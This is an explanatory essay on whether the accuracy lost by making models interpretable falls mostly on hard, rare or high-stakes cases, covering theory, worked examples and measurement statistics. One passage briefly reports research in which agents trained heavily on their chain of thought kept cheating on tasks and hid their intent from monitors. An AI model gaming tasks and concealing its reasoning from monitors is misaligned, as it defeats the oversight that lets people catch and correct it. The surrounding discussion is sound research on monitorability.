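# Is the interpretability tax concentrated on the hardest and most valuable cases?

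## What is the interpretability tax, and what would it mean for it to be concentrated?

The interpretability tax is the performance that an AI system loses when its designers constrain it so that people, or monitoring software, can follow how it reaches its outputs. Such constraints can let a doctor check a written rule against medical knowledge, or let a monitor read a language model's reasoning and catch it cheating on a task. Researchers usually report the loss as a single average over a test set. But an average loss of two percentage points could mean slightly worse answers everywhere, or almost no loss on routine cases and a large loss on a few difficult ones. The tax is concentrated when some group of cases accounts for a much larger share of the total loss than of all cases.

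*Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) presents points cards for predicting which intensive-care patients will die in hospital, built from the records of 30,238 patients. One card uses 15 variables. A patient over 80 gets 13 points for age, and a patient of 45 or under gets none. Blood pressure, urine output and other measurements add more points, and a total of 67 corresponds to a 50% risk of death. A nurse can add up the points at the bedside and see which items drove the result. Zhu and colleagues also trained random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. The forests scored highest of all the methods, but they had about a million parameters, while the cards had at most 82. A forest of that size is a black box, meaning that people cannot directly follow how it gets from input to output.

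The gap was small enough that Zhu and colleagues call the accuracy comparable. They broke results down by diagnosis, ethnicity and sex, but those breakdowns compared the card with older hospital scores, not with the forest. The forest's lead could therefore come from a slight advantage across all patients or a large one in a few.

### Three kinds of constraint

The points card is an example of the oldest kind, a constraint on the model's structure. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or obeys what people know about the domain. Short rule lists and small decision trees fit this description, as do less constrained models that only have to predict a higher risk whenever some measurement rises.

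A modern language model won't fit on a card, so developers instead constrain its chain of thought (CoT), the text it writes while working towards an answer. The network underneath stays as opaque as before. Developers can train the model to write solutions that a checker can verify, or they can avoid training that would distort the reasoning. OpenAI, for example, aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought and publishes test results on how monitorable they are. A solution can be readable without revealing the mechanism that produced it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if a reader can verify it, however the model arrived at it.

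The remaining kind constrains the inside of a neural network to make it easier to inspect. Designers might make an image classifier represent a picture as a set of named concepts before classifying it, or train a network with most of its connections set to zero so that a person can trace the rest.

None of these constraints guarantees that anyone understands the result, so a model can incur the tax and be little easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict the outputs of two readable and two black-box model types, and to identify the most important feature. They found no statistically significant difference between the readable models and the black boxes. People who saw a decision tree often picked the feature at its root, whether or not it was the most important.

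When a black box is explained after the fact, a second model approximates or summarises the first, which still makes the predictions. Its accuracy does not change, so there is no direct tax. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, makes this point about the many explanation methods that work on any model and so leave the choice of model free. But Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, since it would then equal the original model and could replace it. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. There can also be an indirect tax if the demand for explanation constrains the choice of model. For example, a hospital that insists on reliable confidence intervals may end up with a linear model because the theory of such intervals is firmer for linear models.

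### Where the word "tax" comes from

The term "interpretability tax" comes from "alignment tax", which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry defines as the extra developer time, extra computing or lost performance involved in ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people want). Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces that phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

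Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates performance taxes from development taxes (effort and expense) and time-to-deployment taxes. There is a performance tax on a particular capability if the aligned model scores lower on it than the unaligned model. Leike also proposes converting this loss into the extra computing needed to make up for it. If the aligned model always needs the best of two attempts to catch up, the tax is 100%. If it needs the best of four on a tenth of tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though counting only the extra attempts, as in the first example, gives 30%. The second example is a concentrated tax with a mild average, because nine tasks in ten need no extra computing and the tenth needs four times the usual amount.

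Kirchner and colleagues, including Leike, introduced the term "legibility tax" in 2024 for the accuracy lost when a model learns to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify. They cite Leike's post for the idea, though it doesn't use the phrase. They warn that they may have overstated the loss, because they trained the model to use the same text as both its working and its proof. Having a second model rewrite free-form working into a clear proof might recover some of the accuracy.

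"Monitorability tax" has had two uses. In March 2025 OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* paper used it for what developers give up by not training directly on the chain of thought. A little training on the chain of thought made agents more capable and better behaved, but after a lot of it they kept cheating and hid their intent. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* used the term for the extra computation needed when a smaller model reasons for longer. Such a model can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. In both uses, developers accept lost capability or extra computation to keep behaviour easy to monitor.

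### Splitting the average

To measure the interpretability tax, we have to specify a baseline for comparison and how interpretable the model must be. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) looks for the best-performing model at each level of interpretability, which yields a curve instead of one number. The intensive-care cards show such a curve. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, the card scored 0.813 with 10 variables, 0.836 with 15 and 0.858 with 40.

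*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the set of models that a learning algorithm may choose from. Fazelpour infers that the best model in the restricted set can at most match the best model in the full set, because the full set contains both. This is guaranteed only for the average loss on the data used for fitting, not for new data or any particular group of cases.

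For groups of cases one needs a finer quantity. Call a group that shares some property, such as difficulty or rarity, a stratum. Let L be the loss on a case (1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, say). The stratified tax for stratum s is the expected loss of the constrained model minus that of the unconstrained one, given that the case falls in s:

T(s) = E[ L(constrained) − L(unconstrained) | s ]

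If p(s) is the stratum's share of all cases, and each case belongs to exactly one stratum, the average tax is the weighted sum:

T = p(1)·T(1) + p(2)·T(2) + … + p(n)·T(n)

This is the rule that an overall mean is the weighted mean of the group means, so many different patterns give the same T. In the invented figures below, hard cases are a tenth of the total, and the tax is the number of extra errors per hundred cases.

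| Pattern | Tax on routine cases (90%) | Tax on hard cases (10%) | Average tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Concentrated | 0.5 | 15.5 | 2 |
| Reversed | 4 | −16 | 2 |

In the second row, more than three-quarters of the tax falls on the hard tenth of cases. In the third, the constrained model is better on hard cases but worse on routine ones.

A small average tax does not rule out a large tax on a small stratum. If no stratum has a negative tax, the tax on a stratum, T(s), can be as large as the average tax T divided by the stratum's share of cases, p(s). For example, an average tax of one point could come from a loss of 50 points on a stratum that makes up 2% of cases.

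### Hard, atypical, high-stakes and valuable cases

People who worry about a concentrated tax tend to run several properties together. A case can have any one of them without the others:

- A hard case is one that capable solvers often get wrong. Whether a regular filmgoer will give an ordinary comedy three stars or four is hard to predict, though such cases are common and nothing much depends on the answer.
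- An atypical case is unlike most of the training data. A photograph of a cow on a beach may be rare in a training set, but anyone can name the animal, and a mistake would be harmless.
- A high-stakes case may be so because an error does great harm. Matching blood types before a transfusion is routine and easy, and a mismatch can kill.
- The stakes may instead lie in the value of a correct answer. Suppose a compound from a well-studied chemical family plainly fits its target. A wrong prediction wastes one cheap test, while a right one may start a new drug.

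The hardest cases can also differ from the most valuable ones in real data. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) predicted which donated kidneys would be difficult to place with a patient. They found that the prediction was difficult for kidneys of middling quality and easy for the best and worst ones.

Difficulty has to be measured independently of the models being compared. If "hard" cases are defined as those the interpretable model gets wrong, the tax will look concentrated on hard cases whether or not it is.

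### The rival positions

Some researchers accept that the tax exists and expect it to fall mainly on hard cases, where a short rule leaves out something that matters. Pollack and colleagues start from that view and ask where the tax arises. In their data, only one of two readable models was confident on 14.2% of kidneys, and those kidneys account for about two-thirds of the extra decision cost relative to a black box. Some of that result is built in, because the readable models' own confidence defines the group, though the black box also did worst on it. Bell and colleagues offer weaker evidence. Their black boxes and readable models had similar overall accuracy, and the black boxes did better only on a measure specific to the setting, such as precision among the top-ranked quarter of cases, who in a school with few tutoring places would be the students offered one.

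Rudin argues that there is often no tax to distribute. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* trade off, especially for structured data with meaningful features. When she and her colleagues worked on electrical grid failures in New York City, they found at most a 1% difference between algorithms on a fixed dataset. They made significant gains by interpreting the results and fixing the data, and their most accurate predictors were simple. She also points to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. It uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule list based on age and past crimes is equally accurate. She thinks comparisons that do show a trade-off may be unfair if they set a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 against a deep network from 2018.

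Philosophers have generalized this position. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, argue that a genuine trade-off requires two aims that cannot both be satisfied, so finding one model that is both accurate and readable shows that there is no trade-off. Fazelpour notes that many different models often come close to the best accuracy, and some of them may be readable. However, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) concedes that an accurate interpretable model can be much more complicated to create than an accurate black box. In Leike's terms, this moves the tax from performance to development.

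But most of the evidence for this view consists of averages, which can be equal even when there is a loss on one group of cases and a gain on another. In *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) regard a 2025 comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off, but they also complain that most benchmarks rely on aggregate results that may obscure important differences. Their own study splits the results of 16 readable methods on 216 datasets by properties of the dataset, not by case, and it includes no black box, so it cannot measure a tax.

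A third view is that constraints help on unusual inputs, because a constrained model has less room to learn quirks of its training data. When Zhu and colleagues forced predicted risk to move in only one direction as certain measurements rose, accuracy went up on patients from a different set of hospitals. Billa and colleagues found that linear models with a penalty on complexity performed better than ordinary linear regression when the test data differed from the training data. Both results show that a constraint can help, but they compare one readable model with another, not with a black box. If a readable model does beat a black box on atypical cases, the tax on those cases is negative, which is the opposite of what the first camp would expect wherever they are also hard.

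## Why would the tax fall on some cases more than others?

Restricting the choice of model affects the error rate in two ways, usually in opposite directions. Dziugaite and colleagues separate these effects in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. The approximation error of a set of models is the error rate of its best member on new cases. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse member because the training data are limited. A larger set usually has a better best member, but it also contains more models that fit the training data by luck.

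A restriction can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error. The average tax is therefore:

T = (rise in approximation error) − (fall in estimation error)

For example, suppose the best readable model errs on 12% of new cases and the best black box on 10%. With little data, training may produce a readable model that errs on 14% and a black box that errs on 16%. The estimation errors are then 2 and 6 points, and the tax is −2 points. With plenty of data, both estimation errors shrink towards zero and the tax approaches 2 points. If the readable set contains a model as good as the best black box, there is no lasting tax.

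Scarce data do not always favour the readable set, though. The usual limit on estimation error is proportional to the square root of C/m, where m is the number of training examples and C is the set's capacity (roughly, how many different patterns it can fit). If a set contains a nearly perfect model, the limit can be proportional to C/m itself, which shrinks much faster as m grows. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, a black-box set with capacity 100 and a nearly perfect model has a limit of 0.01, while a readable set with capacity 25 and no such model has a limit of 0.05. The black box may then do better on both kinds of error.

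A tax can also arise when an equally accurate readable model exists but nobody can find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three lists of conditions that applies when every condition on at least one list holds. Finding an accurate rule of this form is computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, although a learner can quickly find a much longer formula that is just as accurate. In practice, the tax is often just extra computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that an algorithm for optimised sparse trees took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree-building.

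This framework describes average error, but it suggests why the tax might be uneven. A learner that minimises average error will use a readable model's limited capacity to fit common patterns, so approximation error should rise most on rare ones. But a black box also has few examples of rare patterns to learn from, so its estimation error should be high on them. The tax on rare cases could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which effect is larger.

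### Simple models pool unlike cases

A small decision tree sorts cases into a few groups and makes the same prediction for everyone in a group. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) analyses this kind of pooling in admissions. Each applicant has a true value that depends on a list of features, and a college admits the top-ranked fraction. A simple model groups applicants who match on some features, ignores their other features, and gives everyone in a group the group's average value. If the college stops reading essays, for example, a student with an excellent essay gets the same score as an otherwise identical student with a poor one.

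Averaging spreads the loss unevenly within a cell. If 90 of a cell's 100 patients have a 20% risk of death and the other 10 have a 90% risk, the simple model assigns them all 27%. That is 7 points too high for the 90 and 63 points too low for the 10. Those 10 patients account for half of the total absolute error and 90% of the squared error. If doctors act only on predicted risks above 50%, the whole loss falls on those 10.

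Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple model of this kind is "strictly improvable". This means that some more complex model does at least as well on both the average value of the people admitted and the share from a disadvantaged group at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. To show this, they find a cell that contains disadvantaged applicants above its average value or advantaged applicants below it, and separate those applicants out. The proof assumes that the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants rises steadily with true value.

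Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* drops that assumption for simple models that ignore group membership. It also measures fairness by counting errors, with more weight on those that hurt the disadvantaged group. The proof takes a cell that mixes people with different chances of success, and moves a few disadvantaged people from the part with the highest chances into a cell of their own. They now rank above the people they were pooled with, which improves both accuracy and fairness.

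These theorems show that a better model exists, but the improvement could be tiny. They also assume the true values are known, so there is no estimation error. In practice, splitting a cell leaves fewer examples to estimate each part from. Agarwal notes that the framework does not cover linear classifiers. That would also exclude points cards like the one for intensive care, because they add up separate contributions.

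Pooling hurts the people who are unusual for their cell, and they need not be hard cases. For example, anyone who reads an applicant's excellent essay can see that the applicant is strong. But such an applicant may well be a valuable case, because the purpose of admissions is to find strong students.

Borderline cases can suffer for a related reason. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) consider a tree that has to tell whether points lie inside a ball by asking only which side of a flat plane a point is on. They expect the tree to need more and more questions as the data crowd towards the ball's surface. A tree of fixed size would then make many of its errors there. If there is an empty gap between the points inside and those outside, however, a tree of one fixed depth can separate them however the data are distributed.

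Bressan and colleagues prove that, for a given target and a given type of simple question, exactly one of three things is true:

- Trees cannot approximate the target to arbitrary accuracy.
- Trees can do so, but no general limit on their complexity follows from the accuracy required.
- Trees of a single fixed depth are enough for every distribution of cases and every level of accuracy.

In the last situation, the approximation part of the tax can be made negligible in every stratum, because a small enough average error means the error in each stratum is also small. The tree's fixed depth could still make it too deep for a person to follow, and the theorem doesn't give a way to find the tree.

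### Rare cases may have to be memorised

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asks why the most accurate neural networks fit even the oddest examples in their training data. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species seen from many angles. Most of these subpopulations are rare, and some will appear exactly once in the training data. A learner memorises such an example if it labels the example correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have without training on it.

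When a subpopulation has only one training example, it may be so rare that it is very unlikely to recur. Or it may make up about 1 in n of all cases, where n is the number of training examples, and be fairly likely to recur. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two. When the distribution has a long tail, subpopulations of the second kind add up to a substantial share of cases, so the learner has to memorise the useless examples along with the useful ones.

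Call an example "lone" if it is the only one from its subpopulation in the training data. Feldman proves that a learner's error exceeds the best achievable error by at least the expected number of lone examples it fails to fit, multiplied by a factor that depends on the tail of the subpopulation frequencies. One calculation uses 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then lone. The best achievable error rate is around 15%, and a learner that does not fit the lone examples has an error rate about 7 points higher.

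Further calculations show how the cost varies between groups. They assume ten classes and a learner whose chance of labelling an example correctly rises by at most 50 percentage points when that example is in the training data.

| Group | Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Added error from limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
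| Fewer examples | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| More varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

In a dataset combining the first two groups, the smaller group would make up a sixth of the cases but account for about 32% of the added error. The added error would be concentrated in that group, though far less than it could be with the same average.

Applying Feldman's argument about memorisation to readable models takes a further step. A short rule list has little room for individual exceptions, so it should behave like a learner with limited memorisation. Compressed neural networks have a similar limit, and Feldman cites later experiments in which their performance fell most on atypical examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to cases that combine rare features, where memorising examples of each feature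 separately may also help.

But some models memorise everything and are still readable. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training example and gives a new case the label of the most similar one, and it can show that example as the reason. The long-tail argument gives no reason to expect a tax there. It is also unclear how widely the theory holds. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts experiments on images and language as support, but questions whether the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets and warns that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong.

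### Noisy outcomes leave room for simple models

The main theoretical argument against a tax starts from randomness in the outcomes. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe how it leads to simple models in four steps:

1. Random outcomes make a model's measured loss more variable.
2. Performance on the training data therefore becomes a poorer guide to performance on new cases.
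3. Analysts notice this when they validate their models, and switch to a simpler set of models.
4. A larger fraction of the models in the simpler set come close to the best one, so an even simpler good model probably exists.

The collection of nearly best models is called the Rashomon set. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, validation favoured shallower decision trees. Across 19 datasets, the fraction of good models fell as the model sets grew more complex. They acknowledge that the link between noise and the number of good models rests mostly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) suggests treating similar performance across several different learning methods as a practical sign of a large Rashomon set.

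In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) limits the argument to noisy problems. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so its label isn't random. Rudin thinks this is why very complex networks dominate vision and language but have made little difference on many problems with noisy outcomes. The Rashomon effect may be weaker without noise, so there could be a tax in the fields where frontier models work.

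The same distinction applies to cases within a single dataset. Some cases are hard because the outcome is partly random. Whether someone commits another crime within two years of leaving prison may depend on a job offer that nobody has made yet, and a black box can't predict that any better than a rule list can. Other cases, such as checking a long proof for mistakes, have a fixed answer but are hard because it depends on an intricate pattern. A black box can be more accurate than an interpretable model only on the second kind, so averaging over a "hard" stratum that mixes the two will understate the tax on the cases where it exists.

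Membership of the Rashomon set also depends on average loss, so a readable model in it could still do much worse than a black box on a small subset of cases. Semenova and colleagues give a formula for the average disagreement between the distinct prediction patterns in the set. If a fraction a of the patterns get a case right, that case contributes to the disagreement in proportion to a(1 − a). The contribution is largest when half the patterns are right and zero when all or none are, so two models in the set can differ only on cases that some models in the set get right and others get wrong.

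### A constraint can carry knowledge beyond the data

Everything so far assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. When they don't, a constraint can help by ruling out models that fit the training data but predict badly elsewhere. Suppose we measure how far a spring stretches under weights of up to one kilogram. A straight line and a flexible curve may fit the measurements equally well, but nothing in the data keeps the curve straight at 1.5 kilograms. If the spring still obeys the linear law there, the line, which is the more readable model, will do better on the cases least like the training data. If the weight is enough to deform the spring, the line will be wrong too, possibly by more than the curve.

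So the benefit depends on whether the constraint holds in the new region, which simplicity alone does not guarantee. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) similarly says that black boxes can avoid overfitting if the assumptions built into their form match the data. It recommends the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the problem. Scientific datasets are a good place to test this because researchers often know which laws should carry over.

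*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, 2026) goes further and calls the trade-off an artefact of model design. It reports language models that satisfy formal conditions for interpretability and match equivalent opaque ones. This is evidence that an average tax is not inevitable in language models, where Rudin's noise argument is little help.

### The ceiling and the floor

The tax on a case also depends on how capable the two models are. There is almost no tax if both models nearly always get the case right, or if both nearly always get it wrong. A black box can do much better than a readable model only on cases between these extremes, which suggests that the tax should be largest on cases of intermediate difficulty.

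A standard model from educational testing makes the argument precise. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses it to compare how well language models answer the same questions in different languages. In this model, known as the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the solver's ability minus the difficulty of the question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A solver has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The tax at a given difficulty is the black box's chance of success minus the readable model's. It approaches zero for very easy and very hard questions and peaks halfway between the two models' abilities, at a difficulty of (r + b)/2, where r is the readable model's ability and b is the black box's higher ability.

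The table gives an invented example in which the readable model has ability 0. The black box starts at ability 1 and later improves to 3. The figures are rounded percentages, and the tax is in percentage points.

| Difficulty | Readable model correct | Black box correct (ability 1) | Tax | Black box correct (ability 3) | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 98 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| −2 | 88 | 95 | 7 | 99 | 11 |
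| 0.5 | 38 | 62 | 24 | 92 | 55 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 11 |

With the first black box, there is almost no tax on the hardest questions, because there is hardly any performance to lose. When the black box improves, the tax peaks at a difficulty of 1.5 instead of 0.5, and the tax at difficulty 3 rises from 7 points to 45. If the readable model improved by the same amount as the black box, the peak would move further, to 2.5, but would be no higher than it was at first. In either case, a study of older models could find no tax on the hardest cases, and that result may not hold for newer models. Cases that are hard because the outcome is random are an exception, since no improvement in the black box would make them predictable.

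Whether the tax looks concentrated also depends on the scale used to measure it. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the Rasch model, the black box's odds are higher than the readable model's by the same factor at every difficulty, so a tax that is even in odds looks concentrated in percentage points. The tax can also be measured as a ratio of error rates. At difficulty −4, the readable model makes about 20 times as many errors as the improved black box, although the tax is under 2 points. For an easy but high-stakes task like matching blood types, that ratio could matter more than the larger point losses on harder questions.

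This argument rests on a simple model, and real tests may behave differently. On multiple-choice questions, guessing sets the floor, so two models that both score 25% on four-option questions may both be guessing. More seriously, the Rasch model puts all questions on one scale of difficulty. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for the match between model and question, because models can differ systematically in which questions suit them. A readable model might be especially weak on exceptions to its rules, including ones that other solvers find easy.

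If the ceiling and floor explain the whole pattern, the ratio of the two models' odds should stay roughly constant from easy cases to hard ones. If pooling or a lack of memorisation also matters, the ratio should grow on the cases that a simple rule fits worst, whether or not they are the hardest.

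## How is the tax measured across easy and hard cases?

To find out where the tax falls, a researcher needs a record of which cases each model got right, not just two average scores. The measurement then has five steps:

1. Train the black box and the readable model on the same data, with the same computing budget.
2. Sort the test cases into strata by a rule chosen before anyone sees either model's results.
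3. Run both models on the same cases and compare them case by case.
4. Estimate the tax in each stratum, with a separate margin of error for each.
5. Weight the strata by how often such cases occur in practice and how much an error costs.

The invented example below has 10,000 test cases. The shares are rounded.

| Stratum | Cases | Black box correct | Readable model correct | Tax (points) | Extra errors | Share of extra errors |
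|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 8,000 | 96% | 95.5% | 0.5 | 40 | 24% |
| Hard | 1,500 | 80% | 72% | 8 | 120 | 71% |
| Nearly hopeless | 500 | 40% | 38% | 2 | 10 | 6% |
| All | 10,000 | 90.8% | 89.1% | 1.7 | 170 | |

The tax averages 1.7 points, and the hard cases, which are 15% of the total, account for about 71% of it. The nearly hopeless cases account for little more than their proportional share, because the black box fails on most of them too. If the researcher had combined the hard and nearly hopeless cases into one "difficult" group, that group's tax would have been 6.5 points, and the peak in the middle would have disappeared.

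The ranking of the strata also depends on whether we measure absolute or relative gaps. In percentage points, the tax on nearly hopeless cases is four times the tax on routine ones. But the readable model makes 12.5% more errors than the black box on routine cases, 40% more on hard cases and only 3% more on nearly hopeless ones. The black box's odds of being right are 1.13, 1.56 and 1.09 times the readable model's. A ceiling and a floor alone would keep that ratio roughly constant, so in this example something else, such as pooling, is probably adding to the tax on hard cases. Reporting the raw counts lets readers calculate any of these measures.

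### Matching the two models

The performance gap between two models measures the interpretability tax only if little else differs between them, and tuning is easy to get wrong. Kraus and colleagues reported that their readable neural network could beat explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature and can also include interactions between features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the retitled version of Billa and colleagues' benchmark, found that the boosting machines often did better. It attributes the difference to the earlier study running the boosting machines without interactions. The benchmark gave every method at most 50 tuning trials and 6,000 seconds of tuning for each setting, on a single processor core.

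Equal computing budgets can also skew the comparison. The search for an optimised sparse tree is slow, and under a strict time limit this can reduce accuracy instead of just adding computing time. It helps to report the tax twice, once with equal budgets and once with as much computing as each method can use.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces only the last stage of a pretrained network for tabular data with one whose weights on the training examples people can inspect. On average across 55 datasets, all three readable versions came within 0.12 accuracy points of the version with an opaque last stage. This comparison isolates the constraint unusually well, though the rest of the network stays opaque. The result is an average, so it doesn't show which cases account for any loss.

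### Who decides which cases are hard?

Expert ratings have the advantage that neither model influences them, but they are a poor guide to how difficult questions are for models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) applied the Rasch model to the answers of thousands of language models to rate the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks. It then compared these ratings with human measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak or absent. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

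Other results are similar. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between how hard people rated competition mathematics problems and how hard the problems were for 35 models. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled questions about Indian financial regulation as easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps they required. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models.

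Poor labels make a concentrated tax look more even. Suppose experts pick 1,500 "hard" cases in the invented example, but half of them are routine. The tax in that group is then 4.25 points instead of 8, and the group accounts for 37.5% of the total instead of 71%. If a study finds an even tax across expert-rated strata, bad ratings may be the reason.

Ratings from a panel of other models avoid this problem if they carry over to models outside the panel. Kordi and colleagues tested this on the Qwen3 family, which had not contributed to the ratings, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. The panel doesn't have to be huge. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 12 models of widely varying size for most of their benchmarks and found that the ratings stayed stable when they left models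 out. These researchers prefer the Rasch model to simple failure rates because a question that only weak models miss is easier than one that strong models miss.

However, a panel made up only of black boxes is biased, because it will rate a case as hard if black boxes tend to fail on it, even if readable models do well. This lowers the measured tax on "hard" cases. A panel that includes both kinds of model would reduce the bias. A panel can't help define high-stakes strata, because people who know the field have to judge how serious an error would be.

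### How selection can fake concentration

Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of getting any case right, and their errors are independent. There is no tax between them on any kind of case. Now call "hard" the cases that the readable model missed. The readable model scores 0% on these by definition, while the black box scores its usual 90%, so a 90-point tax appears. On the remaining cases the readable model scores 100% and the black box 90%, a tax of −10 points. The weighted average is still zero:

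0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × (−10) = 0

If the researcher had defined the hard cases by the black box's errors, the readable model would have appeared 90 points better on them.

Real models share many of their errors, which shrinks the artefact but doesn't remove it. If the black box missed half of the cases that the readable model missed, the false tax would be 50 points. Calling a case hard if either model missed it also biases the result. Both models are right on every other case, so any tax must fall entirely on the "hard" cases, whichever models are compared. Pollack and colleagues group kidneys by which readable models certify a decision, which introduces a milder form of this bias.

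Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found a related effect in real test sets. They took four language datasets and removed the examples that were easy for simple classifiers built on one model's internal representations. They repeated this with 18 models, all now old. The filtered sets were harder for most models but especially hard for the model used as the filter, whose rank almost always fell and never rose.

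The filtering also favoured examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, and some of these may be ambiguous or mislabelled. A model that answers a mislabelled example correctly is marked wrong, so a gap between two models on such examples doesn't measure their abilities. Researchers should therefore check the answer key for the hardest cases before interpreting a tax on them.

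A simple null test can check for artefacts of this kind. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes one that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A researcher could adapt it to the interpretability tax by running the black box twice and treating the second run as the readable model. If the rule for sorting cases into easy and hard uses the second run's mistakes, a large "tax" will appear between the model and itself whenever its answers vary from run to run.

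### How many cases are enough?

Hard and high-stakes cases are usually scarce, so the strata of most interest have the widest margins of error. Take the hard stratum in the invented example, and suppose each model answered a separate random sample of cases. The number of cases per model needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.08² ≈ 440

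Running both models on the same cases usually reduces this number. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the variance of the difference shrinks when the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose the black box alone is right on 10% of cases, and the readable model alone is right on 2%. The gap is still 8 points, but about 140 cases are now enough.

Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that in paired comparisons, this variation is typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question needs a gap of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.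 Averaging can't make up for having too few questions, though, because the questions may be unrepresentative.

Even with 10,000 cases, some of the taxes in the invented example are uncertain. Without the benefit of pairing, the 95% intervals are roughly:

- Routine: −0.1 to 1.1 points
- Hard: 5 to 11 points
- Nearly hopeless: −4 to 8 points

Only the hard stratum has a statistically significant tax, but showing that the tax is concentrated there requires testing the differences between strata. The tax on hard cases is 7.5 points larger than the tax on routine cases, with an interval of about 4.4 to 10.6, so this difference is well established. It is 6 points larger than the tax on nearly hopeless cases, but the interval of about −0.8 to 12.8 includes zero. The data therefore can't rule out that the tax is just as large on nearly hopeless cases, even though the table seems to show a clear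 peak in the middle.

A non-significant result is not evidence that there is no tax. To show that the tax is negligible, a researcher should state in advance how large a gap would count as negligible, then check that the whole interval falls within that range. If the limit is one point either way, even the routine stratum narrowly fails this test.

These intervals rely on a normal approximation that breaks down in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracies. The usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the usual interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case runs from about 84% to 100%, and Bayesian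 intervals, which are easier to extend to more complicated designs.

Error bars are also often too narrow because cases come in groups. Ten scans of one patient provide less information than one scan each of ten patients. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

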